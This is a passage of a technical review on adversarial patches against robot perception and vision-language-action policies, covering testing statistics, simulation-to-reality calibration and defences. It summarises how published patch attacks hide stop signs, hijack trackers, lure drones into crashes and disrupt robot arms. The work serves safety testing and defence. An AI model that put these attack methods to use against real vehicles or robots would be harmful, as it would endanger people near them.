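which means 299 rollouts without a single entry. For a limit of 5%, 59 are enough. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is about $3/n$. If the arm enters the box once, the tester needs 473 rollouts in total to make the 1% claim, and must have planned for that possibility. Adding rollouts after a failure until the numbers look acceptable would invalidate the claim.

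Even a 1% limit may be too high, because an arm that makes 1,000 picks a day beside the same sheet of paper could enter the box up to ten times a day and still be consistent with the test result.

The bound also applies only to the conditions the tester sampled from. If all 299 rollouts used one patch under one item in one simulated room, the bound covers only that patch, item and room. Using many patches extends it to patches made in the same way, but an attacker does not pick patches at random. If one patch in 200 works, a random sample of rollouts can suggest a risk below 1%, but an attacker can search until they find that patch and then use it every time.

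More rollouts also cannot make up for a weak attack. Pang and colleagues ran 500 rollouts per suite on $\pi_{0.5}$, but thousands more with the same patch would not have revealed the weakness that DRIFT exposed.

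## Whether a fooled detector makes the whole robot fail

Testing a modular robot takes less work if the tester skips full rollouts and instead photographs a scene with the patch in it, runs the detector on the photographs and counts its errors. Many patch studies stop there, and even those that use a driving simulator may do so. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) put patches on simulated trucks but only fed images from several viewpoints to the detector, so no simulated car had to brake for the trucks. A detector score can greatly overstate or understate the patch's effect on the robot.

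### Why one bad frame may not matter

The tracker in Jia and colleagues' example drops an object only after 60 missed frames. But according to Wang, Luo and colleagues, who ran the simulated-car study, the open driving software Baidu Apollo drops an object after 6 and Autoware.AI after 5.

Some products keep a detected object in memory for much longer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed a traffic sign to four production cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

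Planners also leave a margin. If a car can read a stop sign from 45 metres and needs 15 metres to stop, it can miss the sign for most of the approach and still stop in time. Misses within the last 15 metres don't affect whether it stops at the line, because by then it is too late to brake. A radar or laser scanner may also detect an obstacle that the camera missed, although *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes attacks on those sensors too.

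### When the error carries through

An attacker can exploit the way a tracker corrects detection errors. Jia and colleagues shifted the detected box slightly to one side instead of erasing it. The tracker matched the shifted box to the existing track and estimated that the object was moving sideways. It then predicted the next position too far to that side, so the correct box no longer matched. The false track can last for 60 frames, while the real object must be detected six times in a row before it gets a new track.

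On clips of real driving, shifting the box for three frames diverted the track nearly every time. Attacks that only erased the box for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. These tests ended at the tracker's output, so they don't show how a car would have reacted.

A car's memory of signs can also help an attacker. While a patch that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car might memorise it, a patch that imitates a sign has to work only once for the car to remember the false sign.

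### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot is driving at 2 metres per second towards a person it is already tracking. Its camera takes 30 frames per second. At a distance of 8 metres, the patch on the person's jacket becomes large enough in the image to affect the detector. The robot takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs

$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}=2\times0.5+\frac{2^2}{2\times1}=3\text{ metres}$$

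to stop. That leaves 5 metres, or 75 frames, for the patch to make the tracker drop the person. If the tracker drops an object after 60 misses in a row, and the detector misses each frame independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$P=p^{60}\,\big[1+15(1-p)\big]$$

The 1 in the brackets stands for a run of misses that starts in the first frame. The other term covers runs that start just after a detection in one of the first 15 frames.

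| Miss rate per frame | Chance that the tracker drops the person in time |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0006% |
| 90% | 0.45% |
| 95% | 8.1% |
| 98% | 39% |
| 99% | 63% |

A detector that misses 90% of frames sounds useless, yet the robot would fail to brake in fewer than one in 200 approaches.

But the frames are not independent, because the robot moves less than 7 centimetres between one frame and the next. A patch that worked in one frame will probably work in the next. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a physical test at almost the same speed, in which a phone filmed a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the person with over 90% confidence when they held blank paper, and failed completely when the patch replaced the paper.

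If the average miss rate stays at 90% but misses come in runs averaging 90 frames, with about 10 detections between runs, the chance that the tracker drops the person rises from 0.45% to 54%. If the patch works in every frame of nine approaches out of ten and in no frame of the tenth, perhaps because of the light, the chance is 90%. The average miss rate is the same in all three cases, so testers should film whole approaches and record the longest run of misses along with the average.

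The tracker's settings matter just as much. With Apollo's limit of six missed frames, the tracker would almost always delete the track even if the detector missed the person independently in 90% of frames. The formula also assumes that the robot was tracking the person before the patch took effect. If the patch works as soon as the person comes into view, a tracker that needs six detections in a row may never start a track. With a 10% detection rate, the chance of getting six in a row from any given frame is one in a million.

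The calculation stops at the last point where braking would help. A real test should run longer, because if the track expires while the robot is standing still, the robot may set off again towards the person.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues reproduced published stop-sign attacks, printed the signs and filmed them from a road at 45 to 4 metres. They ran four detectors on the video and measured how often each one missed the sign at each distance. In a driving simulator, they then deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates and let a tracker, Apollo's planner and a controller drive the car. They tested 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), with ten runs for each condition. The best attack had a detector-level success rate of 71.2%, but no attack made the car run a stop sign.

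The 71.2% also overstates the patch's effect. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five from 20 metres outwards, that detector (YOLOv2) could not detect an unpatched sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the patched sign slightly more often than the unpatched one. Subtracting the misses on an unpatched sign would have shown this before anyone ran the simulator.

The group then redesigned the attacks. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ is $s=fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a car driving at constant speed $v$ and taking $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames $F$ in which the sign has a given size follows

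$$\frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}$$

so the sign is small in most frames. Earlier attacks had trained their patches on all sizes equally. Wang, Luo and colleagues matched the training sizes to this formula, and separately limited training to the distances at which a miss could still affect braking. The table shows what each change did to two of the attacks.

| Patch design | Detector-level success, YOLOv2 | Ran the sign at 25 mph | Detector-level success, YOLOv5 | Ran the sign at 35 mph |
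|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Sizes matched to the camera | 74.2% | 90% | 42.0% | 30% |
| Critical distances only | 78.6% | 100% | 46.3% | 40% |
| Both changes | 87.8% | 100% | 62.3% | 100% |

With YOLOv2, the car went from stopping every time to running the stop sign in nine out of ten runs when the attack's average score against the detector rose by three points. The average rose so little because the attack improved mainly at the distances where the car has to decide whether to brake.

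The car's braking setting can produce a similar change. At 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings, the original YOLOv5 patch caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared, but it caused violations in 20% of runs at 3.4 metres per second squared. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the patch works better. A robot that brakes gently to protect its cargo may therefore be easier to attack.

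The zeros in the first row may be too reassuring because the simulator deleted detections at random, which relies on the same independence assumption as the 0.45% figure in the delivery-robot example. The zeros also apply only to stop signs. When the group tested an older attack that prints a patch on a pedestrian's T-shirt, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original attack and about 82% with the redesigned one.

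### Signs read by production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system. To find out how general such results are, Wang, Xie and colleagues took three published attacks that hide signs and computed patches on two surrogate models. They tested the patches on four recent car models, using stop signs and speed-limit signs where the car could read them. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations in three drives at 5 mph in a rooftop car park.

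Two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%, and their figures did not predict which attack would do best. One success came from an attack with a reported rate of 18.9%, while the attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

A combination that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The trials also scored the sign shown on the dashboard, not the car's braking.

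Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs explains much of the gap, and they give formulas for its effect:

$$\text{hiding}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad \text{false sign}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance over which the car can read the sign, divided into $n$ equal bands, and $f_i$ is the share of frames in band $i$ in which the attack works. The car drives at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to memorise a sign, so the exponent is the number of chances to memorise it in each band. If an attack works in half the frames and the car has five chances in total, the patch hides a sign 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. For one real attack with full access to the detector, the formula turned an average frame-level success rate of 56.8% into 6.6%.

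Multiplying the rates treats the five chances as independent. If a patch works either at all of them or at none, it hides the sign half the time rather than 3% of the time. Memory also can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not remember its signs resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, while the car that was fooled remembered them.

### Patches that keep up with the robot

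*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested a patch that moves along with the car, since a car passes a roadside patch in seconds. The researchers hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia, printed it on the shirts of simulated pedestrians and ran each condition ten times. The driving model was an end-to-end policy rather than a modular system, but it describes what it sees in words, so they could count how often it reported a stop sign.

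One patched pedestrian standing by the road raised the average number of stop-sign reports per run from 10.1 to 18.2, but the car never stopped for the false sign. When the pattern was split between two pedestrians who stood still, the model reported 25.8 stop signs per run, and the car again never stopped. When the two walked beside the car, the model reported only 22.3 per run, but the car stopped in five of ten runs. The setup with fewer detector errors therefore affected the driving more. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues think the moving patch kept prompting the car to slow down.

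The controls weaken the case for the optimised pattern, though. An ordinary camellia on the walking pedestrians' shirts stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and plain shirts did once. The difference between five stops with the optimised pattern and three with the camellia could easily be chance. The experiment mainly supports the claim that a stop-sign-like image has more effect when it stays in view.

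An attacker can also put the patch on another vehicle. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacking car that keeps a patch in the victim's view over many cycles of perception, planning and control, in order to steer the victim onto a different route.

### Drones that follow people

Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (*Flying Adversarial Patches*, 2023) computed patches for one drone to carry in front of another drone that follows a person. They tested the patches on a public model and dataset, and predicted from the model's errors that the attacker would be able to take full control of the victim's movements. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, 2023) then flew two real drones and used the patches to lead the victim away from the person it was supposed to follow.

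The drone's design made this easier. Its network estimates the person's position from each image, and the drone uses that estimate to set its next waypoint. As described, the design has no tracker in between to reject a sudden jump in the estimate. The attackers also had full access to the network.

The box-shrinking patch in *FlyTrap* covers an umbrella, which the person being followed opens and points at the drone. If the drone starts at distance $d_0$ and the patch shrinks the box to a fraction $\rho$ of its proper width, the drone stops once the box is back to its original size, at

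$$d=\rho\,d_0$$

With $\rho=0.5$, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 6. To bring it closer, the patch has to shrink the box further as the drone approaches. The first umbrellas did not do this, because the tracker settled on one fixed region of the pattern, such as a small human-like figure. A later design contains smaller and smaller regions for the tracker to settle on.

Against one tracker, the new design raised the frame-level score only from 44.3% to 50.8%. The study counts a drone coming within half a metre as a crash. In the closed-loop test, the old umbrella never caused a crash, while the new one caused a crash from all seven starting distances. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forward until the tracker's box had regained its original size, instead of letting the drone fly, so the test left out momentum and the delays of real flight.

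The group also flew three consumer drones, ten times each, without access to their software. The larger drone started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but it never crashed. The two small drones, which follow from about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, and its average score when transferred between research trackers was 18.2%. A tester who had seen only that score might have skipped the flights. None of the reported flights used a plain umbrella, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from optimisation.

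### Testing the detector and the assembled robot

Testers should first measure the component that the patch attacks, then run the assembled robot in closed loop with the same adversarial and control patches, and report both results. The detector test should cover each approach from start to finish, with a separate score at each distance. The average score alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about the simulated stop signs and the small drones.

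A closed-loop result alone can also mislead. Suppose a robot still stops only because its tracker waits for 60 missed frames before dropping an object. A software update that cuts the limit to 6 could make the robot fail, and nobody would have known that the detector was weak. Closed-loop runs are also slow and expensive, so there are usually few of them. Ten runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of 26%.

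The whole system may also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested OpenPilot, which steers a car and controls its speed under a driver's supervision. With no attack, it crashed in 12 of 120 simulated runs. Ten of those crashes came from one scenario, in which the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop. A tester who tried a patch only in that scenario could easily blame the patch for crashes that would have happened without it.

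Between the two tests, the tester can feed false detections directly to the planner. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes this method for studying the consequences of perception errors without modelling a particular sensor. Chen and colleagues injected errors of 10 to 38 metres in the distance to the car ahead, and small errors in steering. Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident. Injecting errors shows how much error the rest of the system can tolerate, but only the detector test can show whether a real patch produces errors that large.

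Injected errors can also reveal conflicts between parts of the system. When Chen and colleagues combined the distance and steering errors, a simulated driver who took 2.5 seconds to react prevented 69% of the accidents. Adding a software check that limits acceleration and braking commands lowered this to 38%, and then adding automatic emergency braking with its own sensor raised it only to 52%. They attribute the drop to emergency braking overriding the driver, but the command check seems to cause most of it, because the rate was lowest without emergency braking. Testing each part separately would not have revealed this conflict, so the closed-loop test should use the exact combination of software and safeguards that will ship.

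## What simulated results show about real robots

A tester will usually have far more simulated rollouts than real ones. Someone could use them to support any of three claims about the real robot:

1. Some printable pattern can make its policy act wrongly.
2. That pattern will make it fail at a particular rate.
3. No such pattern exists.

Simulation gives good evidence that a weakness exists. The images and physics are artificial, but the policy is real software, and it does output wrong actions when it receives those images. It is still uncertain whether a printed sheet can produce similar images in a real camera, though several robot trials suggest that it can. The evidence is strongest when the simulated robot runs the weights that will ship. Most LIBERO studies instead test a closely related model fine-tuned on simulator images, whereas a product would run one fine-tuned on real images.

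Simulated results are weak evidence for a particular failure rate on a real robot. The rate depends on the printed patch, the lighting, the camera and the motors, and a simulator can model all of them inaccurately. To correct for these errors, the tester has to run some of the same tests on the real robot and compare the results, which researchers call calibration.

A good simulated result is almost no evidence that the robot has no weakness. The attack may have been poor, as the early attacks on $\pi_{0.5}$ were, or the simulator may leave out whatever makes the real attack work. *Phantom Menace* tested attacks on a robot's cameras both in simulation and on a real Franka arm. The attacks used lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound rather than patches. Under the strongest simulated light projection, $\pi_0$ still completed 91% of LIBERO tasks, but on the real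 arm it succeeded in 1 attempt out of 10.

### What changes between the file and the robot

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference between simulation and reality as many separate gaps, in sensors, physics, motors and software. Some of these gaps weaken a patch, and others make it more harmful.

Printing usually weakens an adversarial patch. A printer cannot reproduce every colour in an image file, so the most saturated ones come out duller. The tester can print a chart of known colours, photograph it and build the measured changes into the optimisation used to design the patch. An attacker can do the same, so a failed attack with an uncorrected print is weak evidence of safety.

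A camera captures less of a patch's fine detail from farther away. The patch made by Liu and colleagues has 50 coloured squares along each 25-centimetre side. In a 224-pixel-wide image with a 60-degree field of view, the patch is 49 pixels wide at one metre, or about one pixel per square. At two metres it is 24 pixels wide, and neighbouring squares merge.

A slanted view weakens a flat patch further. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) computed textures for whole objects, such as a mustard bottle, to mislead a policy that uses a wrist camera to guide a gripper towards a soup can. They optimised a flat patch in the same way for comparison. In simulation, the flat patch drew the gripper to itself in 73% of rollouts when the camera faced it almost directly, but in only 10.6% at angles of 70 to 90 degrees. The textured bottle's rate fell from 78% to 34.2%. Testers who try only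 flat patches may therefore underestimate attacks that use a whole object, such as a wrapped parcel.

Lighting can strengthen or weaken a patch's effect. Glare can wash out the patch, but most cameras also adjust their exposure and colour balance to the whole scene, so a large bright patch can darken the object the robot is looking for. A patch pasted into a finished image doesn't do this. To separate this effect from that of the optimised pattern, the control patch should have the same average brightness and colour. In one of Lee and colleagues' real settings, the robot failed 67% to 73% of the time under steady dim or bright light and 50% under changing light from a monitor. If each figure comes from 30 trials, as the percentages suggest, chance could explain the difference.

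Compression and noise reduction inside the camera tend to weaken fine patterns, as Tae and Lee found with JPEG. Smoother patches may still work. The natural-looking patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight* made OpenVLA fail 90% of simulated rollouts even under very heavy JPEG compression.

Motion blur has a similar effect. Suppose a wrist camera with the same resolution and angle of view is 30 centimetres from the table, moving at 25 centimetres per second, with an exposure of a fiftieth of a second. The camera travels 5 millimetres during the exposure, which blurs the image by about three pixels. But a patch that freezes the arm also removes the blur, so it may keep working once the arm has stopped.

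Clutter can hide a patch, but it can also make the robot's task harder even when there is no patch. When other objects covered 40% to 70% of the adversarial object in Lee and colleagues' real trials, the robot still failed 50% to 57% of the time. In their simulator, varied backgrounds raised the failure rate from 81% to 86%. Measuring how much the adversarial texture contributed to these failures requires a control run in the same clutter without the texture.

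The patch's effect can change again between the policy and the motors. Many controllers smooth the commands they receive, for example with

$$y_t=(1-\beta)\,y_{t-1}+\beta\,u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the policy's command, $y_t$ is the command passed to the motors, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the controller follows a change. With $\beta=0.2$, an error that reverses direction at every step shrinks to $\beta/(2-\beta)$, or 11% of its original size. A steady error reaches 99% of its full size after 20 steps, which is one second at 20 steps per second. Wu and colleagues found that the errors under their patch mostly kept pointing the same way, so smoothing might do little against it.

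Delays probably make a patch more harmful. A simulator can pause the world while the policy computes its next action, but a real arm may keep moving. At 25 centimetres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 5 centimetres of wrong movement before any correction. Real robots often have safeguards such as virtual walls or a gradual stop when communication fails. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulations rarely include them. These safeguards turn some dangerous movements into harmless stops, so a simulation without them may overstate injuries and understate failed tasks.

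Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that policies trained in simulation can exploit its inaccuracies. A patch optimised in simulation can presumably exploit them too, and would then be less effective against the real robot. An attacker who optimises the patch on photographs of the real scene avoids this problem.

### Results labelled "physical" that come from a simulator

Some papers use the heading "physical" for results that don't come from a real robot. Wang and colleagues computed one set of patches on simulated LIBERO images and another on BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 recordings of real robots. They called the second set "physical" but tested both sets in LIBERO. Lu and colleagues and *Hidden in Plain Sight* do the same. Every success rate in this table comes from a simulated arm.

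| Attack | Policy under attack | No patch | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA, all three position changes (Wang and colleagues) | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0% | 0% |
| UPA (Wang and colleagues) | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 10.3% | 29.3% |
| DURA, queries only (*Hidden in Plain Sight*) | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Transferable patch (Lu and colleagues) | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
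| Transferable patch (Lu and colleagues) | $\pi_0$ | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The last column shows that a patch computed on real photographs can work on rendered images. A release test needs evidence of the opposite transfer, from rendered images to a real robot, and this experiment involved no printer, camera or motor. UADA's 100% "physical" failure rate comes from simulation. On a real arm, Wang and colleagues' UADA patch succeeded in just over 43% of trials.

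Lu and colleagues give two reasons why their "physical" patches are weaker. The first, that recordings of real scenes contain more clutter, noise, blur and distortion, is plausible. The second is that smoothed movements and mechanical redundancy let a real robot tolerate some wrong decisions. That may be true, but it cannot explain the difference between 5.75% and 40.25%, because both figures come from a simulated arm. The choice of surrogate is a more likely cause. Lu and colleagues computed the simulated-image patches on a version of OpenVLA already fine-tuned on LIBERO, which has more in common with a victim trained on LIBERO.

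### Trials on real robots

A real-robot trial needs a physical robot with a physical patch in the scene. The table lists the patch trials from these studies, along with Lee and colleagues' textured objects and the sensor attacks from *Phantom Menace*. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals.

| Study | Robot and camera | Trials under attack | Success without attack | Control patch | Result under attack | Interval |
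|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UR10e, fixed webcam | 100 over three tasks | Not reported | Not reported | Just over 43% attack success | 34–53% |
| Lu and colleagues | Robot not named | Three tasks, "3 times" | Shown, not counted | Not reported | All failed | 70–100% failure if nine trials, 44–100% if three |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | Franka, one fixed camera | One task, not counted | Shown, not counted | Not reported | Arm froze or wrongly moved forward | Cannot be calculated |
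| Liu and colleagues | Left to the supplement | Left to the supplement | Left to the supplement | Left to the supplement | Both printed patches disrupted tasks | Cannot be calculated |
| Lee and colleagues | Fetch, wrist camera | 120 | Not reported | No plain object reported | 68% failed to reach the target | 60–76% |
| *Phantom Menace* (sensor attacks) | Franka, fixed and wrist cameras | 10 per policy and attack | 5 to 10 out of 10 | Not a patch attack | 0 to 6 successes out of 10 under camera attacks | 0–28% success for 0 of 10, 31–83% for 6 of 10 |

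Wang and colleagues ran a reasonable number of trials, but their 43% attack success rate is hard to interpret without the arm's failure rate when no patch is present. OpenVLA often fails on real arms without an attack. In *Phantom Menace*, it failed 5 of 10 attempts to pick up and place a block. In the ROKAE trials that tested an attacker who sees only the start of a task, it failed 28% and 42% of attempts at two tasks without a patch. If Wang and colleagues counted every failed task as a successful attack, their result could be close to the arm's ordinary failure rate. They did see erratic movements under attack, which suggests that the patch had some effect, but the trials cannot show how large it was.

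*Hidden in Plain Sight* does not give a trial count for its demonstration, but the evidence is stronger than that omission suggests. The arm froze when the patch was present and resumed when it was gone, which would be unlikely if the arm simply failed often. But any unfamiliar sheet of paper might have stopped it, and the experimenters do not report trying a different one.

Lee and colleagues ran the most informative trials on how often attacks succeed. They put a textured cube or cylinder in two settings and ran 30 trials of each combination, using five starting poses for the arm and six for the object. They counted an attack as successful if the gripper did not come within 10 centimetres of its proper target. In 71 of the 120 trials, the gripper went to the adversarial object instead. The trials do not rule out the possibility that a plain cube would also have attracted the gripper sometimes.

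These trials support the claim that printed patterns can disrupt real robots. The ROKAE trials, which did have a clean baseline, also support it. But Liu and colleagues' main paper and the other patch and object studies in the table report no robot results with an unoptimised control, so nobody can calculate a real-world adversarial excess from them.

### What calibration would need

Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as

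$$G_{\text{perf}}=\big|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\big|$$

where $J$ is how well policy $\pi$ does in each environment. For a patch test, the tester should keep the sign, because a simulator that overstates failures errs on the safe side and one that understates them does not. The tester also needs to measure the gap under attack. The results for $\pi_0$ in *Phantom Menace* show why. The simulated figures average the four LIBERO suites at the strongest setting of each attack.

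| Condition | Simulated success | Real successes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.2% | 10 |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 93.2% | 6 |
| Light projection | 91.2% | 1 |
| Electromagnetic image truncation | 76.2% | 0 |
| Laser colour strips | 76.1% | 3 |
| Ultrasound blur | 61.4% | 1 |
| Laser blinding | 52.8% | 0 |

The simulated and real results agree well when there is no attack, so a tester who calibrated only on ordinary performance would have trusted the simulator. But the simulation showed almost none of the effect that light projection had in the real tests. *Phantom Menace* describes the two sets of results as strongly aligned. That is fair in that both show the attacks can work, but the rates are far apart.

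The simulator may not account for all of the difference between the simulated and real results. The simulated policy had learned LIBERO's tasks, while the real one had learned to move blocks from an hour of demonstrations, so the real one may have been more fragile. The paper also suggests that $\pi_0$ may have memorised how LIBERO's scenes, instructions and actions go together, which would let it finish some simulated tasks without clear visual input. A calibration study should avoid both problems by using the same weights, tasks and layouts in simulation and on the real robot.

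Lee and colleagues come closer to this, though their simulator overestimated attack success rather than underestimating it. In their first setting, the average attack success rate was 82.6% in simulation and 75% in reality. In the second, it was 84.2% and 61.7%. Subtracting the first setting's 7.6-point gap from the second setting's simulated rate would have predicted a real rate of 76.6%, about 15 points too high. With only 60 real trials per setting, chance could account for that discrepancy, but it is still a reason not to assume that a correction from one setting will work in another.

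To calibrate a patch test, the tester has to compare the adversarial excess in simulation, $E_{\text{sim}}$, with the excess on the robot, $E_{\text{real}}$. That takes real rollouts with both the control and the adversarial patch. If their success rates are $p_c$ and $p_a$, estimating the excess to within $\pm h$ at 95% confidence takes about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,\big[p_c(1-p_c)+p_a(1-p_a)\big]}{h^2}$$

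rollouts per patch. With rates of 80% and 40%, an accuracy of 10 points takes 154 rollouts with each patch, and 20 points takes 39. At two minutes per rollout, including resetting the table, the more accurate version takes about ten hours.

The tester should include patches of several strengths, because a simulator may be right about strong patches and wrong about weak ones. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend measuring delays, control frequency and other properties of the robot, then adjusting the simulation to match. The tester should also keep some patches aside to check whether the simulation can predict new results, because a tester can easily keep adjusting it until it reproduces the results already in hand.

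The tester can calibrate the camera images separately, without moving the robot. For each camera position, compute the change in the policy's action when the adversarial patch replaces the control:

$$\Delta=\pi(o^{\text{adv}})-\pi(o^{\text{control}})$$

Doing this once with photographs and once with rendered images gives $\Delta_{\text{real}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{sim}}$. If the two have similar sizes and directions, the simulator probably represents the printed patch well. Yuan and Zhang reported a close match between rendered scenes and photographs for classifiers and detectors, which is some reason to expect that this is achievable. The comparison does not cover how errors build up once the arm moves.

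### A staged test

Testing in stages lets the tester find minor problems before risking expensive or dangerous ones. This plan's limits for the picking arm are suggestions, and a heavier or faster robot would need stricter ones.

| Stage | What the tester runs | Condition for moving on | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Adversarial and control patches, with the shipping weights and measured delays | The same procedure breaks the original OpenVLA, and longer optimisation no longer finds stronger patches | None needed |
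| Printed patch before a static camera | The policy computes actions from live images, but the software does not send them to the motors | The action changes match the simulated ones, or optimising on photographs no longer increases them | No power to the motors |
| Slow supervised robot | No patch, control patches and adversarial patches in random order, at up to 25 cm per second, with foam items | No entry into the forbidden box in 59 rollouts with the most dangerous patch, and every test of the emergency stop works | Fence, nobody inside, separate speed and force limits |
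| Full operation | Shipping speed, loads and safeguards, with a dummy in the worker's place | 299 rollouts with no entry, to claim a rate below 1% for the tested patch and conditions | Fence with room for full-speed movement, nobody inside |

A robot that does well in simulation still needs to go through the later stages, but a bad result can end the test early. If a patch drives the simulated arm into the worker's space, that is enough reason to change the design before anyone prints the patch.

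During the static test, the tester should move the camera by hand or on a stand through positions recorded during the robot's normal work, under the site's morning and evening lighting. Twenty positions, five lighting conditions and three patches give 300 photographs, which someone could take in a day. If the printed patch has little effect, the tester should optimise it again on those photographs, because an attacker could do the same.

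Running the robot slowly makes the test safer but also changes it. Camera images blur less, the robot has more time to correct mistakes, and the speed limit cuts off large errors. The tester should therefore raise the speed in steps and repeat the patch and control runs at each speed. The speed and force limits need to come from a controller that does not depend on the policy or its camera, because the patch may affect both. Where possible, someone who cannot see which patch is in use should score the videos.

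A supervisor with an emergency stop cannot adequately protect a person within the arm's reach. If the supervisor takes one second to react, an arm moving at one metre per second travels a metre before it begins to brake. The fence has to allow for that distance and for anything the gripper might drop or throw. In *Phantom Menace*, the attacked arm sometimes released objects unexpectedly or hit its surroundings.

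When the arm has frozen, reaching in to remove the patch is a tempting mistake, because the arm may resume its task as soon as the patch leaves the camera's view or a tester's sleeve covers it. Testers should cut power to the motors before anyone places, moves or removes a patch, and should make sure that the arm cannot drop under its own weight or release its load when the power goes off.

If the arm enters the forbidden box at either speed, the team should stop, correct the design and return to simulation. The team should also repeat the static test after installing a new camera or new weights, even if the robot has already passed at full speed, because either can change how the policy responds to the same printed sheet.

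## Defences and independent safeguards

If tests show that a patch can make the robot move wrongly, the robot's maker can try to make the policy resist patches, limit the harm that a wrong movement does, or both. Most published work concerns the first option. A defence that stops the patches its designers tried may still fail against an adaptive attack.

### Altering every image

The simplest defence changes each camera image before the policy receives it, in the hope of destroying the patch's pattern. Wang and colleagues tried four such methods on OpenVLA and found that their patches got past most of them. The papers they cite for the methods describe JPEG compression and two other techniques:

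- Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels or smooths each pixel with its neighbours.
- Randomised discretisation adds noise to each pixel, then replaces its colour with one from a small palette.

These techniques come from research on changes too small for a person to notice, which may be why they do so little against patches. If colour values run from 0 to 1, rounding them to eight levels moves each value by at most 0.07. That can erase a change of 0.03, but it hardly affects a patch whose squares alternate between black and white. Horiba and colleagues report that JPEG compression and blurring also gave limited protection in the later study by Wang and colleagues, where the attacker sees only the start of a task.

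The first Wang group does not report optimising any patches with the preprocessing in place. Tae and Lee did this with JPEG compression, and their patch regained part of its effect.

Compressing or smoothing a small image adds almost no delay, but strong settings also remove detail the robot needs, such as the edge of a thin handle. The tester should therefore measure how often the robot succeeds with and without an attack at the same setting.

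### Finding and removing the patch

A more selective defence alters only the part of the image where it finds a patch. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, do this without training a new model, by using the attention of the policy's own image encoder. Every 20 control steps, the method goes through a full search:

1. It finds the image tiles that have drawn steady attention over time.
2. It works out from the arm's joint angles where the arm and gripper appear in the image, and discounts attention there.
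3. It picks up to five remaining regions and tries nine edits, such as painting a region grey, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings.
4. It runs the policy on the edited images. An edit qualifies only if a different kind of edit to the same region leaves similar attention on the rest of the scene.
5. It applies the qualifying edit with the highest score, subject to a last check that can leave the image unchanged.

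The score is

$$J=r+0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s_H+|\Delta H|}$$

where $r$ is the share by which the edit reduces attention to the region, $\Delta H$ is how much less uncertain the policy becomes about its next action, and $s_H$ is a scale measured on normal images. The method keeps the edit until the next search, unless the arm moves over the region or the policy's output becomes unusable. It also remembers up to three earlier regions and tries their edits again.

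Zhu and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA in LIBERO, running 80 rollouts without a patch and 240 with each kind of patch. One control patch contained the adversarial patch's pixels in shuffled order. The table gives success rates.

| Patch | All suites, no defence | All suites, RECLAIM | LIBERO-Long, no defence | LIBERO-Long, RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
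| Shuffled pixels | 69.6% | 61.3% | 43.3% | 18.3% |
| Plain grey | 67.9% | 59.2% | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| UADA | 0% | 52.9% | 0% | 38.3% |

With the shuffled patch as the control, the adversarial excess falls from about 70 points to 8. PAD, an older removal method that uses a separate model to outline the patch, reached 40.8% success against UADA. RECLAIM also raised success to 53.8% against EDPA patches, 54.6% against Lu and colleagues' patches and 38.3% against UPA patches.

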